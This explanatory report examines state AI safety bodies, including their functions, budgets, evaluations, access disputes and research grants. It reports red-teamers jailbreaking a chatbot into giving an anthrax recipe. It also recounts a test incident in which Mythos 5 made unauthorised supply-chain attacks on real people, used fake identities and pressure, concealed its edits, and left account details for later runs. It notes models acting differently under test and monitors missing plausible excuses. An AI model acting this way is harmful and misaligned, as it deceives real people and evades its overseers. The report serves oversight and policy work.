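# Institutional models for state AI safety bodies: evaluator, regulator, research lab or standards body

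## What is a state AI safety body, and what forms does it take?

A state AI safety body is a public body whose main task is to understand or reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Many are called "AI safety institutes", but some governments gave the job to an office or a university centre with another name. No country had a dedicated body before 2023, and governments have not agreed on a standard model, as they long ago did for central banks. Staff at the British body test whether they can get chatbots to describe how to make weapons, but they have no power to fine companies, while staff at the European body enforce a law.

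The AI safety institute began in Britain. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes how OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed policymakers to take up risks that companies had previously just briefed officials on. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. It renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and made it the AI Safety Institute in November, around a summit at Bletchley Park where companies agreed to independent testing of their latest models. The United States announced its own institute that month and Japan set one up in February 2024, both under strong British influence, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). The European Union opened its AI Office in the first half of 2024 to carry out a law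 it had been preparing since 2021. In May 2024 ten countries and the EU signed a statement in Seoul promising a network of such institutes.

Counts of state AI safety bodies vary. Araujo and colleagues found seven jurisdictions with something of the kind in October 2024. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) lists ten countries besides Britain, but that number comes from the announcement of the Seoul network, and several signatories, including Germany and Italy, had no dedicated body at the time.

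### Frontier models, evaluations and access

Most of these bodies concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The threshold rises whenever a company releases a stronger model, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. A body that wants to know about the frontier therefore needs regular access to new models, because even a thorough evaluation of one model is out of date within months.

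An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes all three kinds of test at the British institute. To measure capability, staff had models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours, and found that the models could finish it much more quickly. To understand behaviour, they study whether models recognise a test and act differently because of it. A red team, whose members play the attacker, tests the safeguards. Four of them asked a chatbot in various ways for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands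 of automated prompts, and it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

The anthrax session also shows why a reassuring result is hard to interpret. If the testers had stopped at the refusal, they would have recorded a safe answer from an unsafe model. Capability tests have the same problem, because users can extend what a model can do by attaching new tools after release. Variengien and Martinet (2024) warn in *AI Safety Institutes* that tests that work today may not work on the next generation of models. An evaluation is therefore evidence about one model at the time of testing, and it depends on how much effort the testers made.

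Pre-deployment access means a developer lets an outside body test a model before its public release, while there is still time to fix what the testers find. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos, and it published findings six days after the announcement.

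"Access" covers a range of arrangements. Testers with "black-box" access can only send questions and read the answers, while those with "white-box" access can see the model's inner workings. Testers may also receive the model before or after the final training that shapes how it responds. Variengien and Martinet think these differences largely determine how much a safety test is worth. The British AI Security Institute's level of access is not quite clear. The institute claims on its website to have privileged access to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both may be right if companies discuss their safety methods with the institute and keep the rest to themselves.

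### Five functions

An evaluator runs evaluations with its own staff and computers and reports the results. In one report, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of the best closed models. Recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

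A state research lab employs scientists to do safety research beyond testing particular models. It typically publishes papers, such as the British institute's large experimental study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people.

A research funder gives grants to universities, companies or non-profits to do the work. Through the Alignment Project, the UK government offered researchers up to £1 million each, plus computing credits, to study how to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) put the project's total funding at up to £27 million.

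A standards body writes or coordinates agreed technical documents on how to measure, build or manage AI systems. In July 2024, the American institute drafted one on the misuse of models that have both civilian and harmful applications. It covers the main threats, how to set a threshold for unacceptable risk, and how to protect a model from theft.

A regulator has legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties such as fines. The clearest example is the EU AI Office, which can request information from companies that provide models and apply sanctions under the EU AI Act.

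These terms describe roles, and one organisation usually has several of them. The British institute tests, does its own research and funds other people's. It is also moving towards standards work. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026), as AI minister, promised it a significant part in shaping a common understanding of technical standards. Regulation is the only one of the five roles it does not have. The EU AI Office, by contrast, is built around legal powers, which it supplements with evaluations and codes of practice.

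The overlap arises because writing a useful standard for a test requires knowing how to run the test, and designing it is often a research problem. The overlap also makes these bodies hard to classify. Japan's institute said it would not conduct research and development, and Araujo and colleagues expected it to rely on evaluations developed elsewhere. Yet *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a survey published the same autumn by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, lists research and development as that institute's role.

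### Three design questions

A government setting up such a body has to decide what the body does and what it can compel others to do. Britain's institute depends on companies agreeing to give it early access to their models. The EU wrote access into law, but its office has to enforce rules against the same companies whose cooperation its testers want. The Centre for Future Generations expected that to make trust harder to build.

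State AI safety bodies also differ in their mandates, the risks and tasks that governments officially assign to them. The British institute works on the most serious risks, mainly cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. The bodies in Singapore and the EU have wider mandates and must weigh safety against innovation and the spread of AI through the economy. Some critics of the narrow mandate think it neglects national competitiveness, while others object that it leaves out fairness and bias.

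The remaining choice is which ministry, agency or institute hosts the body. The host provides the body's money and staff rules, and sometimes its head. The American body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency whose funding Congress sets each year. When the centre's director resigned in July 2026 after three months in office, NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

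The three choices are linked. Singapore gave the work to an existing university centre. Such a centre is unlikely to have the power to issue fines, so the choice of host largely determined the body's powers.

### Ten bodies compared

The table below lists ten of these bodies. The British budget and staff figures come from the institute itself, and the American budget comes from the New York Times report. The other sums date from 2024 or earlier and come from Araujo and colleagues and the Centre for Future Generations. "Not checked" means that a government may or may not have published the information.

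| Jurisdiction and body | Host | Main function | Legal powers over developers | Budget or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Evaluator; also research lab and funder | None | £66m a year; more than 100 technical staff |
| US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Evaluator and standards body | None in 2024; later position not checked | About $10m for 2026 (press figure) |
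| EU: AI Office | European Commission | Regulator; also evaluations and codes of practice | Can request information and apply sanctions | €46.5m to set up (2024 figure) |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Evaluation methods and standards | None in 2024 | Not checked |
| Korea: signed the 2024 network statement | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
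| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Nanyang Technological University, under the state media and communications authority | Research and testing | None in 2024 | S$50m to set up (2022 grant) |
| Canada: AI safety institute | Not checked | Evaluations, as planned in 2024 | Not checked | C$50m over five years (2024 figure) |
| France: AI Evaluation Center | Inria, a computer science institute, and LNE, a measurement laboratory | Research and new evaluation methods | None in 2024 | Not checked |
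| India: AI safety institute | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Australia: AI security centre, opened 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The figures in the money column are not directly comparable. Britain's £66 million comes every financial year, whereas the EU's €46.5 million was a start-up sum that the Commission moved from existing budgets, and Canada's C$50 million works out at C$10 million a year. Britain's lead is therefore larger than it first appears.

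### The "first wave", and how much of it is left

Araujo and colleagues' grouping of the bodies that existed in 2024 is still a useful starting point. Their "first wave" consists of the UK, US and Japanese institutes. All three were technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Evaluations were central to their work and fed into three broader functions: research, standards, and cooperation among governments, companies and scientists.

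The other bodies fitted the first-wave model less well. The EU AI Office appeared at about the same time but had much stronger powers and a far wider remit. The Centre for Future Generations argued that the office is not an AI safety institute and might do better to concentrate on enforcement. Singapore and Canada looked potentially similar to the first wave. France had put innovation alongside safety, and Araujo and colleagues wondered whether France might begin a second wave that would appeal to developing countries.

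They also gave reasons for the first-wave design. Advanced AI changes faster than most policy fields, and a small body of specialists can keep up where a large department could not. Without regulatory powers, the specialists avoid a good deal of procedure and political fighting. The body can still bargain for access, because companies know that the state could legislate if they refuse. The evidence for these claims was thin in 2024, when only Britain had published significant work on actual evaluations.

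By late 2026, Araujo and colleagues' description of Britain's institute looks more accurate than their argument about bargaining. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed in November, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), that the institute still has no regulatory powers, and added that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor the disclosure of incidents. Two months earlier, the White House had asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing press reports, say that access returned after 17 days. The prospect of British legislation did not prevent the interruption. Araujo and colleagues' account of the bargain had left out the companies' home government, which has more influence over them than Britain has.

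Britain's institute, at least, has also kept its technical character. It hires from the leading AI companies even though its pay below the senior ranks is capped at £145,000. The emphasis on safety has survived more in the institutes' work than in their names. Britain and the US both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and Kyle (2025), the British minister responsible, said the new British name better reflected the institute's existing focus on risks with security implications.

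The idea that the three form a group has weakened most, and "first wave" now describes their shared origins better than how they operate. At the exchange rate in the New York Times report, Britain's £66 million a year is about $88 million, nearly nine times what the American centre was due to receive in 2026. The British institute now answers to the centre of government, following the reorganisation in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The American centre still had no statutory basis in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to provide one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

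The predicted second wave is harder to judge. India and Australia have both created institutes since the scheme appeared, but that does not show whether they put innovation first, as France seemed to. The New York Times counts China among the countries with an institute like Britain's, but in 2024 Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in the Chinese AI Safety Network. If that was still true in 2026, the network would not count as a state body.

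## What does a government gain by testing AI models itself?

A government that tests AI models itself can learn about them without relying on the companies that sell them. How much it can trust the results depends on the details of the tests. In April 2026 the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic had just announced the model but had not released it to the public. UK AISI published enough about the evaluation for an outsider to follow most of it.

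### One evaluation from start to finish

UK AISI cannot demand a model, so it needed Anthropic's agreement to test Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* does not give the terms. Its *Incident Report*, from August, describes the usual arrangement for cyber tests. Developers let the institute switch off their classifiers, which are filters around a model that block dangerous requests, so that testers can see what the model can do without them. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but only the developer can supply one before release or without its filters.

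The testers then need a threat model, a description of the attacker and the victim they have in mind. For Mythos Preview, the attacker already had access to a network and told the model to attack it. The victim was a small organisation with weak defences. Both choices make the attack easier than many real ones.

UK AISI used two sorts of task. The first was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. AISI's full set has 96 challenges at four levels of difficulty, according to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The lowest level needs a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the highest corresponds to more than ten years' experience in the field. Each challenge tests a narrow skill, such as breaking encryption or working out how a program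 functions from its compiled code.

A real intrusion combines dozens of such steps, so UK AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. Its 32-step corporate attack takes place in "The Last Ones", a range with about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The model starts by exploring the network and has to take control of all of it. A second range, "Cooling Tower", adds operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.

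Once a run starts, the model works alone, issuing commands and receiving the output until it succeeds or reaches its limit. The testers set that limit in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In April they allowed five attempts at each challenge, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt for the easier ones and 50 million for the harder ones. Mythos Preview had ten attempts at The Last Ones, of 100 million tokens each. It was still making progress as it approached that limit, and UK AISI expected a larger budget to produce better results, so the score depends partly on the limit the testers chose.

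Scoring these tasks takes little judgement, because the model either retrieves the flag or fails to, and in a range the testers count completed steps. Human experts do their work earlier, building the networks and grading the difficulty. Questions about biology or chemistry have no flag, so someone with the right training has to read the answers. UK AISI only estimated that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours, so comparisons with human speed are less reliable than the step counts.

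Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure reveals little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

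The testing body should then report its findings to the developer. Outsiders see less of this step than of any other, and UK AISI did not mention it in its account of the Mythos evaluation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, linking to the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, credit UK AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but that count does not show how many the companies fixed.

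The public version gave success rates by difficulty, step counts plotted against tokens, comparisons with earlier models, and advice to organisations on basics such as security updates and logging. It also stated the test's main weakness, which was that nobody defended the simulated networks and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

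UK AISI had warned that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to separate the best models. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, describes its next range, Zero Energy, the hardest it had ever built. The range imitates a company network whose design had passed a security review, and its builders planted no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, a set-up error gave it a head start, and the network still had no security team watching it. Even so, the range was already too easy for the best model when AISI published results from it.

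### Evidence that developers could not supply

In July 2026 UK AISI used the same kinds of test to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 challenges. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI based the gap of four to seven months on these comparisons. It treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

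Ministers can use the figure as a rough measure of preparation time. Once an open model reaches a given level, attackers can run it on their own machines, where no company can monitor them or withdraw the model. Safeguards barely slowed the testers, who tried again a few times when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task. The open models were also cheaper, with one full-length run on a range costing $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either Claude model.

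Ministers could not have got a figure they could trust from the developers. Companies that sell closed models would gain from restrictions on open ones, so ministers would have reason to doubt their warnings that open models were catching up. Companies that release open models have the opposite interest. Identifying the trend also requires years of records. UK AISI has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023, and it could say that the gap had narrowed only because its internal tests in 2025 had put the gap at six to ten months.

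UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so its estimate probably understates their abilities slightly. The estimate also applies only to hacking. The same lag can't predict when an open model will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large jump. Applying it anyway would give a date between August and November 2026, but UK AISI warned against that kind of projection.

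The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. Within days of the release, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it well below the most recent frontier models. The two governments therefore had a preliminary assessment of its cyber capabilities before the planned publication of the weights, after which nobody could have recalled the model.

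### Staff, money and containment

UK AISI tests AI models with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, confirms an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. That is nearly twice its existing annual budget, but the Treasury's entry gives no period for the sum, so the yearly increase is unclear.

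The computing for a test of this kind costs little. Ten attempts at The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 cost about $850 at the prices above. People who can build a convincing network are probably harder to find, and UK AISI has to recruit them on lower salaries than companies pay. Other testers can reuse some of their work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes already use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software.

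Containment is harder, because UK AISI asks very capable models to hack with their filters off. In late July 2026 it was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, in 122 runs with seven models. The testers had given the models open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In ten runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

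In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. The model researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. In another run, the model left messages on GitHub, which hosts the project, offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Models in later runs found and used the accounts.

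On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour. But the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general monitoring, because nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran.

UK AISI found no real-world harm and acknowledged its own part in the incident. Its testers had deliberately given the models open internet access, so the models had not broken out of their secure environment. The institute had accepted that risk with weaker models and had been too slow to reconsider it. OpenAI's account adds that the instructions named the networks the models could attack but did not say how they could use the internet. In some runs a faulty prompt also implied that the task had no legitimate solution, although models misbehaved in some runs with the correct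 instructions too. UK AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is building monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

A state evaluator adds a risk of its own, because few other places run the most capable models with their filters off. The accident also gave UK AISI its first observation of a model deceiving real people without specific prompting, which no planned test had produced.

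Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, the institute based a test on the accident to check whether the new model would behave the same way. This time other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing could reach a real person. GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulations, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

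### How well the case for testing holds up

Supporters of in-house testing say that it gives a government independent knowledge, and the open-weight comparison supports this. Critics reply that tests miss things, which is true, and results can become outdated quickly. When the AI Security Institute tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, the model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The improvement on the first range could be luck, but the result on the second is harder to explain that way. Anthropic had changed what the model could do without changing its name, so a government that relied on the first report would have underestimated it. Tests can also overestimate a model, since a network without defenders makes it look more dangerous than it would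 be against a good security team.

Behaviour is harder to measure than capability, because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic and UK AISI both studied the July incident and found newer models less aggressive than Mythos 5. They disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have noticed the evaluation, in which case the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. UK AISI could not settle the question by testing, but without its own staff and records the British government would have had only Anthropic's interpretation.

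That is also the best argument for the second supposed benefit, the ability to judge developers' claims. Jones (2026) recalls in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the original Mythos led to crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers. Anthropic had said the model was too dangerous to release, which was also a way of advertising it. UK AISI was able to check, and confirmed that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks but declined to claim more. Its finding was narrower and more useful than the claim that had alarmed the ministers.

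The weakness of government testing is that nobody has to act on the results. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for unauthorised attacks before OpenAI released it on 3 September, and the public learned the result on 28 September. The result did not prove that the release was unsafe, because the testers had switched off filters designed to block such attacks. But if they had found something worse, they could only have told OpenAI and ministers, and later the public.

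Defenders can still act on the findings. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the model got through Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

The claim about speed has the clearest support. UK AISI published on Mythos Preview within a week and helped to assess Kimi K3 in even less time than Moonshot AI had allowed before publishing the weights. A government without trained testers and ready-made tasks would first have had to recruit staff and write tasks. But developers set the timetable. Jones reports that UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the same week that OpenAI released it, which leaves a developer little time to fix a serious problem. A fast team also needs a model to test, and the lack of one became a practical problem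 for UK AISI that same month.

### The access dispute of September and October 2026

The US government began controlling access to American frontier models before the dispute over British testing. In June it imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users. The Commerce Department was worried that people could get around the models' safeguards. The restrictions lasted several weeks, and the government had lifted them by 1 July, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models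 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, for approved partners only. American testing organisations received it, but UK AISI did not. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out before a release. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI continued to collaborate closely with companies, including Anthropic. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to the British testers that same week, so at this stage the problem looked like one company's decision about one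 model.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Kelly counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

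*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior American official who gave Politico two reasons for reviewing models before UK AISI tests them. The United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, either US agencies had finished reviewing GPT-6 Astra before the British tested it, or the policy had an exception. Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, and both companies declined to comment. Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

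The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, UK AISI could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied privately. The evidence was weak at first. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story, relies on the Telegraph's report, and neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had responded to Reuters when it appeared. The Zero Energy results gave the report some support in December, because UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's help. The results do not show whether Anthropic ever gave UK AISI Mythos 5.1.

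The usual figure of 17 days for the interruption is the time between the two newspaper reports. The White House may have made and withdrawn its request on other dates. When the Telegraph reported the reversal, UK AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for the 40 days since its launch.

The White House had some reason to ask for first access, since a model that can find security flaws could do real damage in the wrong hands, and it did not ask for Britain to be shut out permanently. But the order matters a great deal to a pre-release tester. Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were already on sale when the request became public. If UK AISI had to wait until after a launch, it could still describe a model but could not help the developer fix it beforehand.

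Voluntary testing turned out to need the consent of both the developer and its home government. UK AISI had spent years building relations with developers, but these did not protect its access once the US government objected. The White House did not need a law. It asked, and at least one company appears to have complied, about three months after the same government had cut off that company's foreign customers. British ministers regained the access by lobbying, so it now depends partly on relations between the two governments. A British law compelling companies to share models would strengthen the institute's position, but it could also leave those companies facing contradictory demands from Britain and the US.

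Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that UK AISI should rely less on pre-release access, support Britain's private testing companies, and study problems such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. The institute could still do some testing if developers withdrew their consent entirely. It can download open-weight models without permission and pay to use released closed models with their filters on. That would be enough for much of the comparison between open and closed models, but not for the April evaluation of Mythos Preview, which was not on sale.

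## Should the state do safety research itself or pay others to do it?

A test produces a verdict on one model, such as how many steps of an attack it completed, while research produces an explanation or a method that people can apply to other models. After Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project during a British test in July 2026, UK AISI could tell from its records what the model had done, but not why it had done it or whether other models would do the same. A government that wants such answers can employ its own scientists or pay scientists elsewhere. Canada has mostly paid others, while Britain does both.

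### A state lab investigates its own accident

Besides testing models, the UK AI Security Institute researches safeguards, alignment and control. Alignment research studies how to build models that do what people intend. Control research develops ways to stop a model from doing harm even when it tries to, in case alignment fails.

In November 2026 six of the institute's researchers published a study of the July accident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked whether the model had mistaken its victims for part of the exercise. Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas" in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If that was an ordinary mistake, better information should have stopped the attack.

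The researchers could check this because, when the record of a task grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary and the model continues from there. They took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the model was on the real internet. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet connection generated the responses. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would hurt a real person and whether the rules of the test allowed it.

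With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI often attacked where they had said an attack would harm real people. That finding depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

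Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often concluded from this that the maintainer was an AI, although a human programmer using such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue, so they suspect motivated reasoning. This matters beyond the one accident because companies use software to check models' reasoning for signs of trouble, and that software can miss trouble when the model gives a plausible excuse.

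A university team could not have started this study, because it used unedited transcripts of UK AISI's own accident, the models' full reasoning, and versions of the models without their cyber filters. Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that only a few researchers on each side could read the unedited transcripts. The study included Mythos 5.1, so UK AISI had by then obtained the model that Anthropic had withheld from it in September.

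An organisation outside government could also have done this work if it had the records and the developer's trust. UK AISI is sharing the transcripts and the relevant access with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, so that METR can do its own review. Even with the records and that trust, some questions remained out of reach. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's safety training carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not investigate this without detailed information about how Anthropic had trained it.

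### How Canada pays for research

Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute is housed in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, whose *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes the design. An office in the ministry handles policy and international work, and the research runs in two streams. In the first, scientists propose the questions and receive funding through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that also runs much of the country's AI strategy. In the second, the government chooses the questions and the National Research Council, a federal research body, carries out the projects. The Government of Canada's founding announcement, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), already described this split.

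CIFAR received C$27 million, a little over half the size of the institute's budget, and has spent it slowly. It put C$2.4 million into 12 projects in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Ten were one-year Catalyst Grants of C$100,000, each supporting up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The other two, longer collaborations called Solution Networks, received C$700,000 each. One works on protecting courts from AI-generated evidence and the other on AI models' bias against dialects (Academica, *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*). CIFAR announced another C$1 million for four projects in February 2026 and a further award of just over C$1 million in March. That makes about C$4.4 million, or roughly a sixth of CIFAR's money, in the institute's first 16 months.

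The National Research Council's stream had 13 projects under way by the time of the ministry's briefing. They covered deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and new benchmarks and evaluations.

When Canada's AI safety institute opened, its mandate included testing models, but officials had not decided whether to seek access before release, a senior official told The Logic. In its AI strategy of June 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada promised the institute another C$50 million, equal to its original budget, to track risks, do technical research and evaluate models. The institute's original design had left most of this work to others.

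### Britain's grant schemes

UK AISI runs its grant schemes alongside its own lab. The first was the Systemic Safety Grants, for research on what happens when hospitals, banks or power grids come to rely on AI. The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 to support work on questions such as how to protect AI systems from attackers. The Alignment Project, which opened that July, is much larger than either. Its funding also comes from the Canadian and Australian governments, charities and several AI companies.

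| Scheme | Awards | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Catalyst Grants | 10 | C$100,000 | C$1m |
| Canada: Solution Networks | 2 | C$700,000 | C$1.4m |
| UK: Systemic Safety Grants | 20 | Up to £200,000 | About £4m |
| UK: Challenge Fund | Not checked | £50,000 to £200,000 | Not checked |
| UK-led: Alignment Project | 60 | £50,000 to £1m | £27m |

The British figures come mainly from the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page. The total for the Systemic Safety Grants is less certain. It comes from Cummings (2026), *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, a blog post by a company that sells grant-writing services. It exactly equals 20 grants of the maximum size, so the amount actually awarded may be lower.

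### One call, from the question to a result

The Alignment Project's timetable shows how long it takes to turn public money into a finding. The UK AI Security Institute began by setting two broad questions, which it describes in *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Applicants chose their own topics within those limits.

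Applications to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week for the first sift. Applicants who passed then had four weeks to work on a full proposal with a research sponsor, and UK AISI planned to tell them the outcome between 5 and 19 November.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose among more than 800 grant applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then judged the full proposals, and 60 won grants.

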